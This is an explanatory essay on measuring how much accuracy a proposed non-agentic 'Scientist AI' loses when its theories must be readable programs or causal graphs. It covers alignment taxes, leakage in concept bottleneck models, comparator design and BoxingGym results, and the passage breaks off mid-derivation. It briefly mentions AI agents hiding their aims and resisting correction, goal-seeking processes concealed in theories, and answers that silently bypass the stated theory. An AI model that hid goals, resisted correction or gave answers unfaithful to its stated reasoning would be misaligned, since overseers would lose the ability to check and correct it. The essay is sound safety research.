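# Measuring what a scientist AI loses by stating its theories as programs or causal graphs

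## Scientist AI, explicit theories and the cost of a safety restriction

A Scientist AI is a proposed type of artificial intelligence (AI) that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern neural-network research, developed the proposal with collaborators at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, and later at LawZero, the non-profit he set up to build it. The proposal responds to the worry that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, may acquire aims their developers never chose, and that a capable enough agent could hide those aims and resist correction. A Scientist AI would only answer questions, and it would give its answers as probabilities. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses and choose experiments. Developers could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the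 action when the estimate is too high.

People who rely on a scientist AI will want to check its theories, and the most direct way to allow this is to require it to state them in writing. The explicit-theory format is a strict version of that requirement: every theory the system relies on must be a program or a causal graph that people can read and run. An ordinary neural network can instead store what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read, so it might predict better, or equally well with less computing. If the difference is large, developers who accept the restriction will fall behind those who don't.

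### How the system would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides Scientist AI into two parts. The world model takes in observations and proposes theories to explain them. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right given those theories. Neither part carries memory from one question to the next, and training rewards neither for what happens in the world after an answer. These are among the paper's main reasons for calling the system non-agentic.

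The world model does not settle on a single theory. It spreads its belief over many, in what statisticians call a posterior distribution, which rewards a theory for fitting the data and for being short. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier post, gave an example of a brevity term that leads to this rule:

weight of theory T ∝ 2^(−L) × P(D | T)

Here L is the length of the theory in bits, in some fixed language, and P(D | T) is the probability of the observed data D if the theory is true. If two theories fit equally well but one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. This length penalty applies only once, whereas the reward for fit builds up with every observation. A theory that makes each of 1,000 independent observations just 1% more probable gains a factor of about 21,000, which more than offsets a 10-bit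 penalty. With plenty of data, then, a long theory can still get a high weight if the extra length makes it more accurate.

The inference machine answers a question by averaging the probabilities that its theories imply for the answer, with more weight on the more credible theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that a certain drug is dangerous. The average will show a substantial risk. An ordinary network might have learned only the other theory in training, and would then report no danger.

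Nobody can compute that average exactly for a problem of realistic size. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it rained, but calculating the probability of rain from wet grass means summing over every other way the grass could have got wet, including causes not mentioned in the question. They propose training a neural network to approximate the sum, using as many synthetic cases from the world model as the computing budget allows. They compare this with the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large network. A theory can likewise be short even when its consequences are very hard to work out. A rule about the format of theories therefore constrains the compact part of the system but leaves the large network as opaque as before.

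### Programs and causal graphs

A probabilistic program is code that describes, with random choices, how data could have come about. Here is a theory of a garden in three lines, with invented numbers, where flip(0.3) comes out true 30% of the time:

```
rain      = flip(0.3)
sprinkler = False if rain else flip(0.2)
wet_grass = flip(0.9) if (rain or sprinkler) else False
```

Each run of the program produces one imaginary morning. We can estimate the probability of rain given wet grass by running the program many times, discarding the mornings when the grass is dry, and counting how often it rained on the rest. Rain with wet grass occurs in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all runs, and sprinkler with wet grass in 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 12.6%, so the probability of rain is 27 / 39.6, or about 68%.

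A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from its direct causes, together with a rule for each variable. The rule computes the variable's value from the values of its direct causes and an independent random input. The same garden needs three arrows: from rain to sprinkler, from rain to wet grass, and from sprinkler to wet grass.

Unlike a table of correlations, the arrows show the effects of interventions, which are changes that someone makes from outside. In this garden the sprinkler never runs in the rain, so anyone who sees it running can conclude that it isn't raining. Someone who turns the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about the weather, and the probability of rain stays at 30%. Both answers follow from the graph because an intervention removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler and leaves everything else unchanged. Bengio favours causal theories because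 one model covers a whole family of altered situations, including ones absent from the data. He also notes that one can intervene on a program's variables in the same way while it runs, so the two formats overlap a good deal. Programs can express more, since they can loop and create new variables as they run.

A theory stated as a program or a causal graph can still be false. Several causal graphs with different arrows can imply the same statistics, in which case even unlimited passive observation can't distinguish them without experiments or outside assumptions. This is one reason the design considers many theories at once.

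### Why someone would impose the rule

The idea of constraining the form of the theories predates the 2025 design. In *AI Scientists*, a post from May 2023, Bengio suggested that developers might be able to restrict the system to a language people understand, including mathematics and programming languages. His later post proposed programs as one way to represent hypotheses, because a program can express any computable function.

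The most obvious benefit of explicit theories is that researchers can read them. To find out what an ordinary network has learned, they must interpret its internal activity, which is slow and uncertain. A gardener who knows that the sprinkler runs on a timer, whether or not it rains, can see that the second line of the program above is wrong, fix it, and run the program again to see which predictions change. No one can do that with a few billion network weights. Bengio adds that the preference for brevity should also favor familiar science, since a theory that builds on known concepts or cites a published result takes fewer bits to state than one that has to define everything from scratch.

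The other benefit is that a goal-seeking process, one that shapes predictions to bring about an outcome, is harder to hide in an explicit theory. Bengio and colleagues argue that in a world model made of many small mechanisms, each with few causes, such a process would need additional bits, and every 10 of them would cut the theory's weight about a thousandfold. The process would also tend to distort the theory's predictions, and the worse fit would lower its weight further. If the theory is a short program, a human reader might also notice the extra lines.

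This argument is reasonable but has weaknesses, and its authors say the threat needs more research. The arithmetic describes the exact posterior, but a real system would use a learned approximation, and the arithmetic does not show that the approximation errs in the safe direction. A reviewer also cannot reject every theory that contains a goal-seeker, because any good theory of human behaviour will include people with goals. The reviewer must distinguish a theory that describes an agent from one that acts as an agent, which is easier when the theory is forty lines of code rather than forty thousand.

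The rule also leaves several things unprotected, including the step from theory to answer. Bengio and colleagues expect that the system's quick, often more precise answer to a particular question will generally remain uninterpretable, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain each step. A reader may approve every line of a theory while the network that produces the answer draws on something else, a problem known as leakage.

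Stating a theory as a program does not guarantee that anyone can understand it, since a file with a million fitted coefficients is also a program. The 2025 design lets the world model output the parameters of a machine-learning predictor as a theory, but only as a last resort, because such a theory is far from compact. A readable, correct theory can still be used to cause harm. Someone could use a sound model of a pathogen to build a weapon, or repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do next and carry out the answers, which would make the predictor part of an agent.

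### LawZero's design is looser than the rule

LawZero does not currently propose requiring a scientist AI to state its theories as programs or causal graphs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 14 July 2026) describes a system in which a neural network estimates the probability of natural-language statements. Each statement must be either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Statements may include mathematics and code but don't have to.

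The Predictor is the network that does the judging. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a given question, and the Predictor estimates whether each one is true and combines the results. For example, if the question is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which the Predictor would assess. The Explainer may link its statements into a chain or a graph, but it doesn't have to. The Predictor may also skip the Explainer and answer directly, without a written theory.

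The mathematics still uses programs. Bengio and colleagues define the ideal posterior over causal models, and they treat each model as a program that supplies a rule for every variable. But that posterior is far too large to compute, and training only pushes the Predictor's answers toward it. The working system does not have to write out any of the programs. Similarly, the 2025 design called for theories that form causal models but allowed their logical statements to be in natural or formal language.

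A programs-or-graphs rule is therefore stricter than the design LawZero now describes. A statement such as "compound C slows the growth of this tumour" would be acceptable in LawZero's system, but would not meet the rule until someone supplied the variables, the arrows and the strength of the effect. Good performance by LawZero's system would therefore not show how much a scientist AI loses under the stricter rule. The looser design does share one weakness with the rule. Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor could hold beliefs that never surface as statements, and they regard the problem of eliciting them as only partly solved.

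### The designers' claim that little would be lost

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that a Scientist AI could be far more interpretable than a single large network while reaching "as strong or stronger predictive power". They argue that a graph of small mechanisms represents separate causes separately, so when one part of the world changes, the rest of the model should still hold and predictions should carry over better to new conditions. They also expect the system to need less real-world data, because the data only have to identify a compact theory, which can then generate training examples for the inference machine.

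Human science gives this some support, since Newton's laws are short and predict very well. But the same paper contains two reasons for doubt. First, systems with an explicit model of their world have dominated in games and simulations, where programmers supply the rules, but have generally done less well when they had to learn the rules from data, as a Scientist AI would almost everywhere. Second, up to 2025 researchers had tried the paper's methods for sampling theories from the posterior only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of frontier AIs to write out. Whether the methods would scale to anything like general science was an open question.

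Bengio and colleagues (2026) claim that the new design involves no fundamental loss of predictive expressivity compared with a standard language model. They argue that, for any beginning of a text, one can form a statement that is true if the text continues with a particular word, and that the Predictor's probabilities for such statements reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. They present this lack of loss as an engineering requirement that they have not verified empirically. The claim is also about what the system could represent, which is weaker than a claim about what it will learn on a fixed training budget.

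The stricter rule would pass an expressivity test just as easily, but passing tells us little. Any neural network that runs on a computer is already a program, so a format that allowed programs of every length and kind would exclude nothing, and the AI would lose nothing by using it. The AI starts to lose something when the programs have to be short enough to read and it has to find good ones among a vast number of candidates, and the size of that loss can only be found by measuring it.

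### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning whatever a developer gives up by building the safer version of a system when a less safe version was available. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the idea a central place in a 2019 talk on the state of the field. The metaphor is useful because it draws attention to how much developers must give up to use a safety technique. If they must give up too much, a technique that works may find no users.

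In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned system can be used. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He put the delay for GPT-3 at about nine months, which later fell to three as the team reused data and code.

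Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax as extra computing: if the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the baseline, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. In his other example, the model produces four answers on a tenth of all tasks. He puts that tax at 40%, but by his own definition it should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

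The tax can be negative, meaning that a safety measure improves the system. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The tests measured helpfulness to users, so they are weak evidence about scientific prediction, but they are a reason not to assume that a safety measure must make a system worse.

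All three kinds apply to the explicit-theory format. The restricted system may predict less accurately. Its developers have to build tools that search for programs and graphs, and have to pay people to read what comes out. The search and the reading both take time, which could delay release. The sum of all this is the competitiveness tax: everything the restricted system loses or pays extra relative to an unrestricted comparator, the system without the format rule that serves as the baseline. Development costs and delays show up in budgets and calendars. Performance is harder to pin down, and four measures divide the work:

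- **Accuracy gap:** the difference in prediction error between the two systems on the same data and budget.
- **Compute multiplier:** the factor by which the restricted system's computing exceeds what the comparator needs for the same performance.
- **Domain coverage:** the share of scientific problems on which the restricted system comes within a stated tolerance of the comparator.
- **Extrapolation gain:** the restricted system's advantage, if it has one, on data from conditions unlike those of its training.

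## Deciding what the restriction forbids

All four measures compare a restricted system with an unrestricted one, so the restriction has to be defined before anyone can measure the loss it causes. If "theories must be programs" allows only short formulas, the loss may be large, but if it allows any program, there is no loss, because a neural network is a program too.

### Four levels of strictness

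| Level | What a theory may be | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Anything, including network weights | Whether the answers turn out to be right |
| Statements | Sentences that are true or false | Whether each sentence is plausible and fits the evidence |
| Open programs | Code or causal graphs whose steps may call a neural network | The steps and their order, and each network's output against measured data |
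| Closed theories | Code or causal graphs with no network calls and a limit on fitted numbers | Every step, every number and, by running the theory independently, every prediction |

Only open programs and closed theories fit the explicit-theory format.

A system that forecasts how a tumour will respond to a drug might state its theory as a sentence, such as "compound C slows the growth of this tumour". A reader can look for trials that contradict this sentence, but can't use it to work out how large the tumour will be next week. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues allows one more check, because the probabilities of different statements have to be consistent. If the system is 90% sure the drug reaches the tumour, and certain that it works once there, it can't consistently give the drug only a 20% chance of working. All numbers in this example are invented.

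An open program for the same forecast could have two lines:

```
growth    = network(biopsy_image)
next_size = size * exp(growth - 0.02 * dose)
```

The reader can now see that a higher dose lowers the forecast by the same proportion for every patient, and can compare the network's growth figures with the growth of untreated tumours. But the reader can't see which features of the image produce those figures. "Growth" is only a programmer's name for a number, which may also carry information about the patient's age or the hospital that took the biopsy.

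A closed theory would replace the network with something like growth = 0.05 × dividing_fraction, where dividing_fraction is the share of cells that a pathologist counts as dividing. Two fitted numbers remain, and anyone with a calculator can check the forecast.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, contains a similar scale for world models. The lowest level is no world model, followed by a trained black-box simulator and then a learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it assigns enough credence to particular human-made models. The next level requires human experts to audit the causal models fully. A system's place on this scale depends partly on how much checking people have done, whereas a format rule considers only how much they could do. A closed program of 50,000 lines that nobody has read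 would satisfy the format rule but not the audit requirement. A format rule is easier to fix before a measurement, because software can enforce most of it and the result doesn't depend on who the auditors were.

### A neural network is also a program

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Written out, that is a short program with a long table in it:

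```
W1, W2 = [0.0132, -0.4471, ...]     # one million numbers
hidden = max(0, W1 @ inputs)
answer = W2 @ hidden
```

Requiring only that a theory be a program allows this file. Causal graphs have the same problem. Each variable in a graph needs a rule, but the definition doesn't require the rule to be simple, so a graph with one arrow from "everything we measured" to "outcome" can use the whole network as its rule.

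In the 2025 design, only the length penalty keeps such last-resort components rare. Bengio and colleagues set no upper limit on a theory's length because they want the family of theories to be expressive enough.

How well the penalty works depends on the amount of data. A network with a million 16-bit weights makes a theory 16 million bits longer, so the theory's prior probability is 2^16,000,000 times lower than that of a very short rival. If the network makes each observation 7% more probable than the rival does, it gains about 0.1 bits per observation and overtakes the rival after roughly 160 million independent observations. A field with a few thousand careful measurements will never reach that number, but one with billions of sensor readings might.

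This is a reasonable way to form beliefs, since enough evidence should be able to justify a complicated theory. But it works badly as a definition of the restriction, because the restricted system could turn into the unrestricted one in exactly the fields with the most data, which would make the average tax look small.

### A limit in bits

The rule can close this loophole by capping the number of bits in a theory's unexplained parameters, meaning numbers that the system fitted to data and that nobody can justify in any other way. At 16 bits each, an equation with 5 fitted constants uses 80 bits, while a table of one million weights uses 16 million. A cap of 1,000 bits would leave room for 62 constants, which is enough for most textbook equations but far too few for a network that processes images.

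The cap has to count bits rather than constants, because a single constant with 4.8 million decimal digits can store the entire table. A program can also replace the table with a million if-then branches, so arbitrary branches and thresholds should count too. It can call an outside library that contains a trained model, so the rule needs a list of approved libraries. It can also give each of 100,000 patients a fitted "frailty" score, which adds 1.6 million bits even though the equation itself is short. Constants with independent support, such as the speed of light or a published half-life, can be exempt as long as the citation supports the value itself, which a link to a weights file does not.

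I know of no principle that picks out the right cap.

Some good theories need hundreds of constants, and a tight cap would exclude them along with the disguised networks. A developer should therefore run the measurement at several caps, say 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits, and report the loss at each. If most of the loss disappears between 1,000 and 10,000 bits, people can decide whether they are willing to read theories with 600 constants.

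### The theory and the inference machine

The cap applies only to theories, so whoever sets the rule must also decide whether the inference machine may remain an opaque network. A stricter rule could require the system to answer by simulating its theories directly, or by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore possible explanations in small random steps. Bengio and colleagues prefer a network because those methods can be very slow and inaccurate. One reason is that a sampler can get stuck near one good explanation and miss others far away.

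A ban on learned inference would also conflict with the cap on bits. Bengio and colleagues point out that the equations of quantum physics take few bits to state, but nobody can use them directly to predict how a large molecule behaves. Chemists rely on approximate rules that are less general but take much less computation. A tight cap favours the short equations, which a ban on learned inference makes unusable for large systems.

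If the rule exempts the inference machine, it should still specify what the machine may learn from. In principle, the network can train entirely on synthetic cases generated from the theories, so that the theories are its only source of facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues also allow training on real data, which may well improve the answers but also lets the network learn regularities that appear in none of the theories.

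### How leakage happens

Such leakage makes the tax look smaller than it is, because the restricted system keeps some of an unrestricted system's accuracy while appearing to obey the rule.

Much of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers with roughly the structure of an open program. A network estimates whether a picture shows certain named features, or concepts, such as black wings. A second model predicts the species from those estimates. In principle, a reader who sees the estimates sees everything that went into the answer.

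Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a network's outputs for a set of concepts can carry other information, even when the concepts themselves are useless for the task. They took pictures of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to predict only whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer was always no, so a second network that received only these outputs should have been right 50% of the time when classifying digits as odd or even. It was right 69% of the time. The first network gave probabilities instead of yes or no, and these varied with the shape of the digit. For example, if sevens tended to score 0.1% on "is it a four" and sixes 0.3% (invented figures), the second network could learn to tell them apart.

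In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. They gave the model concepts for the signs of only two. An ordinary network that received the true signs of those two scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A short calculation confirms that this is the highest score possible with that information. The concept model scored 0.999 because the decimal values it assigned to the two concepts also encoded information about the third sign.

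Rounding every judgement to yes or no removes any extra information carried by the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on information. Some unintended information can still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information about a picture than one would expect.

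Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage leakage in their 2026 design. The system's probabilities for its explanatory statements feed into its final answer, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support the conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which the training objective penalises. This penalty may help, but it doesn't establish that the finished network has no leakage, so the network still has to be tested.

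### Running the theory alone

The 0.875 in the experiment with three quantities is a ceiling. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same idea to define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. By that definition, the digit experiment has 19 percentage points of leakage.

For a scientist AI, the equivalent test is to run the written theories without the inference machine and compare their predictions with the system's answers. The garden program gives a 68% chance of rain when the grass is wet, and 10,000 simulated wet mornings are enough to estimate that figure to within about one percentage point. Suppose the system answers 85% in November and 50% in July, and those answers are more accurate than the program's. The program has no variable for the season, so the system must be getting that information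 from outside the program.

The tester has to run every theory to which the system gives substantial weight, because a system that averages over twenty theories will often give different answers from its most heavily weighted one. The tester should also compare individual answers, since two sets of forecasts can have the same average accuracy and still differ on many questions. A harder problem is that direct simulation takes too much computation for all but fairly small questions, and good results on those are weak evidence about the large questions the inference machine is meant to answer.

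Researchers also measure leakage as excess information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the following score for a single concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's judgement of it, and y is the correct answer to the task. I(a; b) is the amount of information that a gives about b, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. A score of 0.05 means the judgement carries extra information equal to 5% of that uncertainty.

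A low score can mislead, however. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) computed the average score for four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. The lowest by far, 0.002, belonged to a design that predicts directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. Little information leaked through its concepts because it wasn't using them to predict.

### Editing the theory

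A more direct way to catch a bypass is to change the theory and see whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose someone edits the garden program so that the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry mornings instead of 20%. The chance of rain given wet grass should fall from 68% to 35%, because the sprinkler now accounts for most of the wet grass. If the system still answers 68%, it isn't using the sprinkler line of the program.

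The test is fair only if the inference machine has access to the edit. In the 2025 design, a question can specify which theory to assume, so a tester can ask for the answer under the edited theory. Without that feature, the developer would have to retrain the inference machine on cases from the edited program.

Skirzyński and colleagues ran a test of this kind on pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on body features such as foot shape. They trained concept models to classify the robots, then rounded some of each model's concept judgements to yes or no. The rounding changed no stated concept, so a model that relied only on the stated concepts should have kept its accuracy.

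When the standard model's concepts had correct labels in training, its accuracy on the affected robots changed by 0.0 points. Two more flexible designs, which represent each concept with a list of numbers, lost 15 to 18 points even with correct labels. When software had chosen or labelled the concepts, a simple concept model lost 5 to 11 points from rounding. Giving that model the true concept values also lowered its accuracy, by 5 to 15 points.

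The researchers then tried correcting concepts on real photographs. On 25 species of bird, a model with automatically labelled concepts identified 84.8% of the pictures correctly, but only 44.5% after the researchers had corrected every concept. A model trained on human labels improved from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird results come from a single training run. The effect was also less clear on images of skin lesions, where the automatically labelled model fell from 69.7% to about 60% after a few corrections but recovered to 68.8% after all of them. Still, the bird results show how badly leakage could distort a measurement of the tax, since anyone who saw only the 84.8% might conclude that the concept format reduces accuracy very little.

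The rounding test probably overstates leakage somewhat. A judgement of 55% may reflect uncertainty, and rounding it to yes discards that uncertainty along with any hidden signal. For the automatically labelled models, rounding also pushed each score towards the end of its usual range, which could itself cause errors.

Programs allow a cleaner version of this test. A tester can rename the variables and reorder lines that don't depend on each other without changing any of the program's predictions. If the system's answers still change, the inference machine is responding to the wording. For example, it may associate the word "tumour" with facts from its training data that aren't in the program.

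### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating all leakage, because real lists of concepts almost always leave out something the task needs and a model confined to such a list will predict badly. In his tests on bird photographs, performance fell more in designs that limited leakage when he shortened the list. He would accept what he calls benign leakage, as long as the model still responds properly when a person sets the concepts to their true values.

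The robot experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy a model can lose when a concept is missing. Skirzyński and colleagues gave 40% of the test robots a type of foot that no listed concept covered. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, against 92% of the others. Leakage didn't reliably make up for the missing concept. One of the flexible designs encoded the missing foot shape almost perfectly in its internal numbers but made little use of it.

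Espinosa Zarlenga's position makes sense for someone who wants a useful classifier. But the tax includes accuracy lost because a theory leaves something out, and a leak that makes up for this loss makes the tax look smaller than it is. A developer who still decides to release the leaky system should publish its accuracy alongside the accuracy of its theories run alone, since readers can check only the theories.

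## Choosing the comparator and separating the causes of a gap

Once a developer has fixed the rule, the next decision is which system to compare with. The tax is a difference between two errors, so a bad rival makes it look small. Suppose the restricted system gets 12% of its forecasts wrong and a well-built comparator gets 8% wrong, which is a gap of 4 points. Against a careless comparator that gets 11% wrong, the gap is only 1 point, although the restricted system hasn't improved at all. (These figures are invented.)

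The cleanest comparator is the same system without the requirement to state its theories as programs or causal graphs. It starts from the same network and receives the same observations, but it may state its theories in any form or not at all.

### Matching the two systems

A system that chooses its own experiments also creates its own data, and it may predict better simply because it chose well, so the comparator needs the same data. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, tested a system in which a language model proposes equations, software fits them to measurements, and the system then picks the experiment for which the surviving equations' predictions differ most. The comparator was the same language model, which read the measurements in its prompt and predicted new outcomes directly. Murphy ran this comparator twice, once with experiments it chose itself and once with the experiments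 the system had chosen. Only the second version compares how well the two methods predict from the same data.

Computing budgets are harder to match, and Murphy says his comparison does not match them. His system spends most of its time fitting equations on ordinary processors, while the direct predictor spends all of its time running the language model on specialised chips. A developer could convert both to money at market prices, which is crude but puts them on one scale. Training also needs to match, since a comparator built on an older or smaller network will lose for reasons unrelated to the format.

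The search budget is the number of attempts each system gets. If the restricted system tries a hundred programs and keeps the best, the comparator should get a similar amount of computing to try different network designs, settings or prompts.

Tools can matter as much as the network. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which studies whether language models can forecast the results of training runs, isolates the effect of tools by testing the same models in a single call, as an agent that can run Python, and as an agent that can also search the literature and public code. Adding search raised the cost per question from $0.17 to $0.58 for Claude Opus 5, so a tool uses up budget as well as adding ability. The search software also removed every result from the project that had produced the training run in question. A test of scientific discovery needs a similar filter for both systems, or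 one of them may look up the law it is supposed to discover.

Differences in human help are the easiest to overlook. Murphy's system began its blood glucose task with four models of how the body handles glucose and insulin, and its chemistry task with nine standard reaction mechanisms. Starting from existing knowledge is sensible, and chemists do it too, but a comparator that doesn't receive the same list has less help. Engineering time is also a form of help. If a team spends six months on the restricted system and an afternoon on its rival, the result mostly reflects that difference in effort. Ideally, someone with no stake in the gap being small would tune several comparators, and the developer would report the gap against the best one.

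### Why the best unrestricted system cannot do worse

Suppose the unrestricted system may also write programs and causal graphs. Everything the restricted system can do is then open to it as well, including following the rule to the letter. The restricted systems form a subset of the unrestricted ones, and the minimum over a set can't be higher than the minimum over one of its subsets:

lowest error of any system ≤ lowest error of any system that obeys the rule

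If both systems have the same data, budget, tools and measure of error, the unrestricted system at its best does at least as well as the restricted one, so the tax (the error added by the restriction) is zero or more. When a restricted system wins a comparison, the cause must be limited data, limited search or a poor comparator.

Limited data can favour the restricted system because a strict format rules out many wrong answers. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is a straight line and we have ten noisy measurements. We could fit a line, which has two coefficients, or a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten. The polynomials include every line, so the best polynomial is at least as good as the best line. But a polynomial fitted to the ten points will pass through all of them, so it fits the noise too. At the measured inputs, its expected squared error around the true line equals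 the noise variance, while the fitted line's is a fifth of that. With 1,000 measurements, the errors fall to 1% and 0.2% of the noise variance, and the line's advantage almost disappears.

Limited search has a similar effect. A large network may be able to represent the right answer, but training may settle on a worse one, while a search over short programs finds it because it has fewer candidates to check. A comparator is poor if its builders never allowed it to write a program or run a fitting routine.

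A negative tax can still matter in practice, because nobody has the best possible system. If explicit theories predict better with current data and methods, a developer can adopt the rule without falling behind. The advantage may not last, because a competitor can copy the programs without accepting the rule, using them where they help and networks elsewhere, and because the benefit of ruling out wrong answers shrinks as data accumulates.

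The same reasoning came up in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview published by 80,000 Hours (2026). Bengio suggested that a Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems. The host, Rob Wiblin, doubted it, since companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if it were. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand his work, that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their current recipe. He was in effect claiming that their search is limited, which is plausible for an industry in a race but needs support from a measurement against a strong comparator.

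### BoxingGym: one language model, with and without a program

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison that comes fairly close to a matched design. They used *BoxingGym*, a set of ten simulated scientific settings in which an AI can run experiments. In one, the AI chooses times at which to count a population of falcons, then predicts the count at other times. They tested GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, on its own and as part of a system called Box's Apprentice. In that system, GPT-4o also writes a probabilistic program, software fits the program to the data, and GPT-4o uses the result.

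The table gives the prediction errors after ten experiments when the model had a description of the task. Always guessing the average expected before any experiment scores zero, and lower is better.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between money now and later | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Signal strength from hidden sources | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| Spread of an infection | −1.06 | −1.02 |
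| Students' answers to test questions | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Length of dugongs (sea cows) by age | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Number of peregrine falcons | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Moral choices about self-driving cars | 0.36 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o did better alone on seven tasks and tied on the other. Each figure averages only five runs, and only the falcon and self-driving tasks show differences much larger than the variation between runs. When Gandhi and colleagues withheld the task description, the program version did slightly better on three of seven tasks. They conclude that the program gives no consistent improvement. They noticed that GPT-4o tended to write programs that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

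The programs looked more useful in a second test, where GPT-4o explained its findings to another copy of itself that had seen no experiments. With a program, the explanations led to better predictions on six of the eight tasks, though most of those differences were also within the noise.

These numbers don't measure the loss caused by the explicit-theory format. GPT-4o still gave the final answer and could ignore its program, so the version with a program was the less restricted of the two. By the inclusion argument, its best possible result was at least as good as that of GPT-4o alone, yet it usually did worse. The two versions also chose their own experiments, so they learned from different data. The program version wrote one candidate program at a time and didn't search among alternatives. The researchers left out two of the ten settings because GPT-4o couldn't reliably write working programs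 for them. A measurement of the loss should count such failures, since a user would get no theory.

### A later test reverses the result

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, returned to five of the BoxingGym tasks with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added three other sets of simulated experiments. In their system, the language model only proposes formulas. Numerical software fits the constants, weighs the formulas against the data and makes the predictions. The system asks for 12 formulas at the start and three more after each experiment, or about 100 over 30 experiments. On all four benchmarks, it finished with a lower average error than the same language model predicting directly. It also beat Box's Apprentice on the BoxingGym tasks, even though the average for Box's Apprentice left out 5 failed runs of 15. Murphy, who ran his system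 on BoxingGym with Claude Opus 4.7, also reports good predictions from explicit models.

Too much changed between 2025 and 2026 to credit the reversal to one cause. The language model was stronger, the search was larger, and the formula now produced the answer instead of guiding the language model.

Yuh and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment that helps explain the difference. They collected 20 random observations in each of 217 simulated cases. Claude proposed 11 formulas based on the first ten, and the researchers added the true one to the list. They then gave four methods the same list and the same 20 observations. The next table shows the methods' errors relative to direct prediction.

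| Method | BoxingGym tasks | All four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language model picks a formula and its constants | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Same formula, with constants fitted by software | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Software picks the formula and fits the constants | 0.67 | 0.21 |

Explicit formulas cut the error by almost four-fifths, but this is weak evidence of a large negative tax because the direct predictor had no fitting software. An unrestricted system that could run Python could fit the same formulas and get the same error of 0.21, or it could fit a statistical model that isn't a theory. The researchers had also removed the variable names and, on three of the benchmarks, the task description, so the language model could make little use of what it knew about science.

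Other evidence suggests that a directly prompted language model is a weak comparator for numerical work. *SlowLab* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models choosing experiments on genes and molecules responded little to earlier results and did worse than classical methods. So the Yuh experiment is good evidence that language models should leave the arithmetic to software, but much weaker evidence about what an unrestricted developer would lose by accepting the format.

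### Three places where accuracy can go missing

Suppose the comparator is strong and the restricted system still predicts worse. The developer then needs to know why, because the remedies differ. Four errors, all measured on the same questions, are enough to divide the gap:

- U is the error of the unrestricted comparator.
- B is the error of the best theory that the format allows.
- F is the error of the theories the system found, with their consequences worked out exactly.
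- R is the error of the system's actual answers.

The total gap is then

R − U = (B − U) + (F − B) + (R − F)

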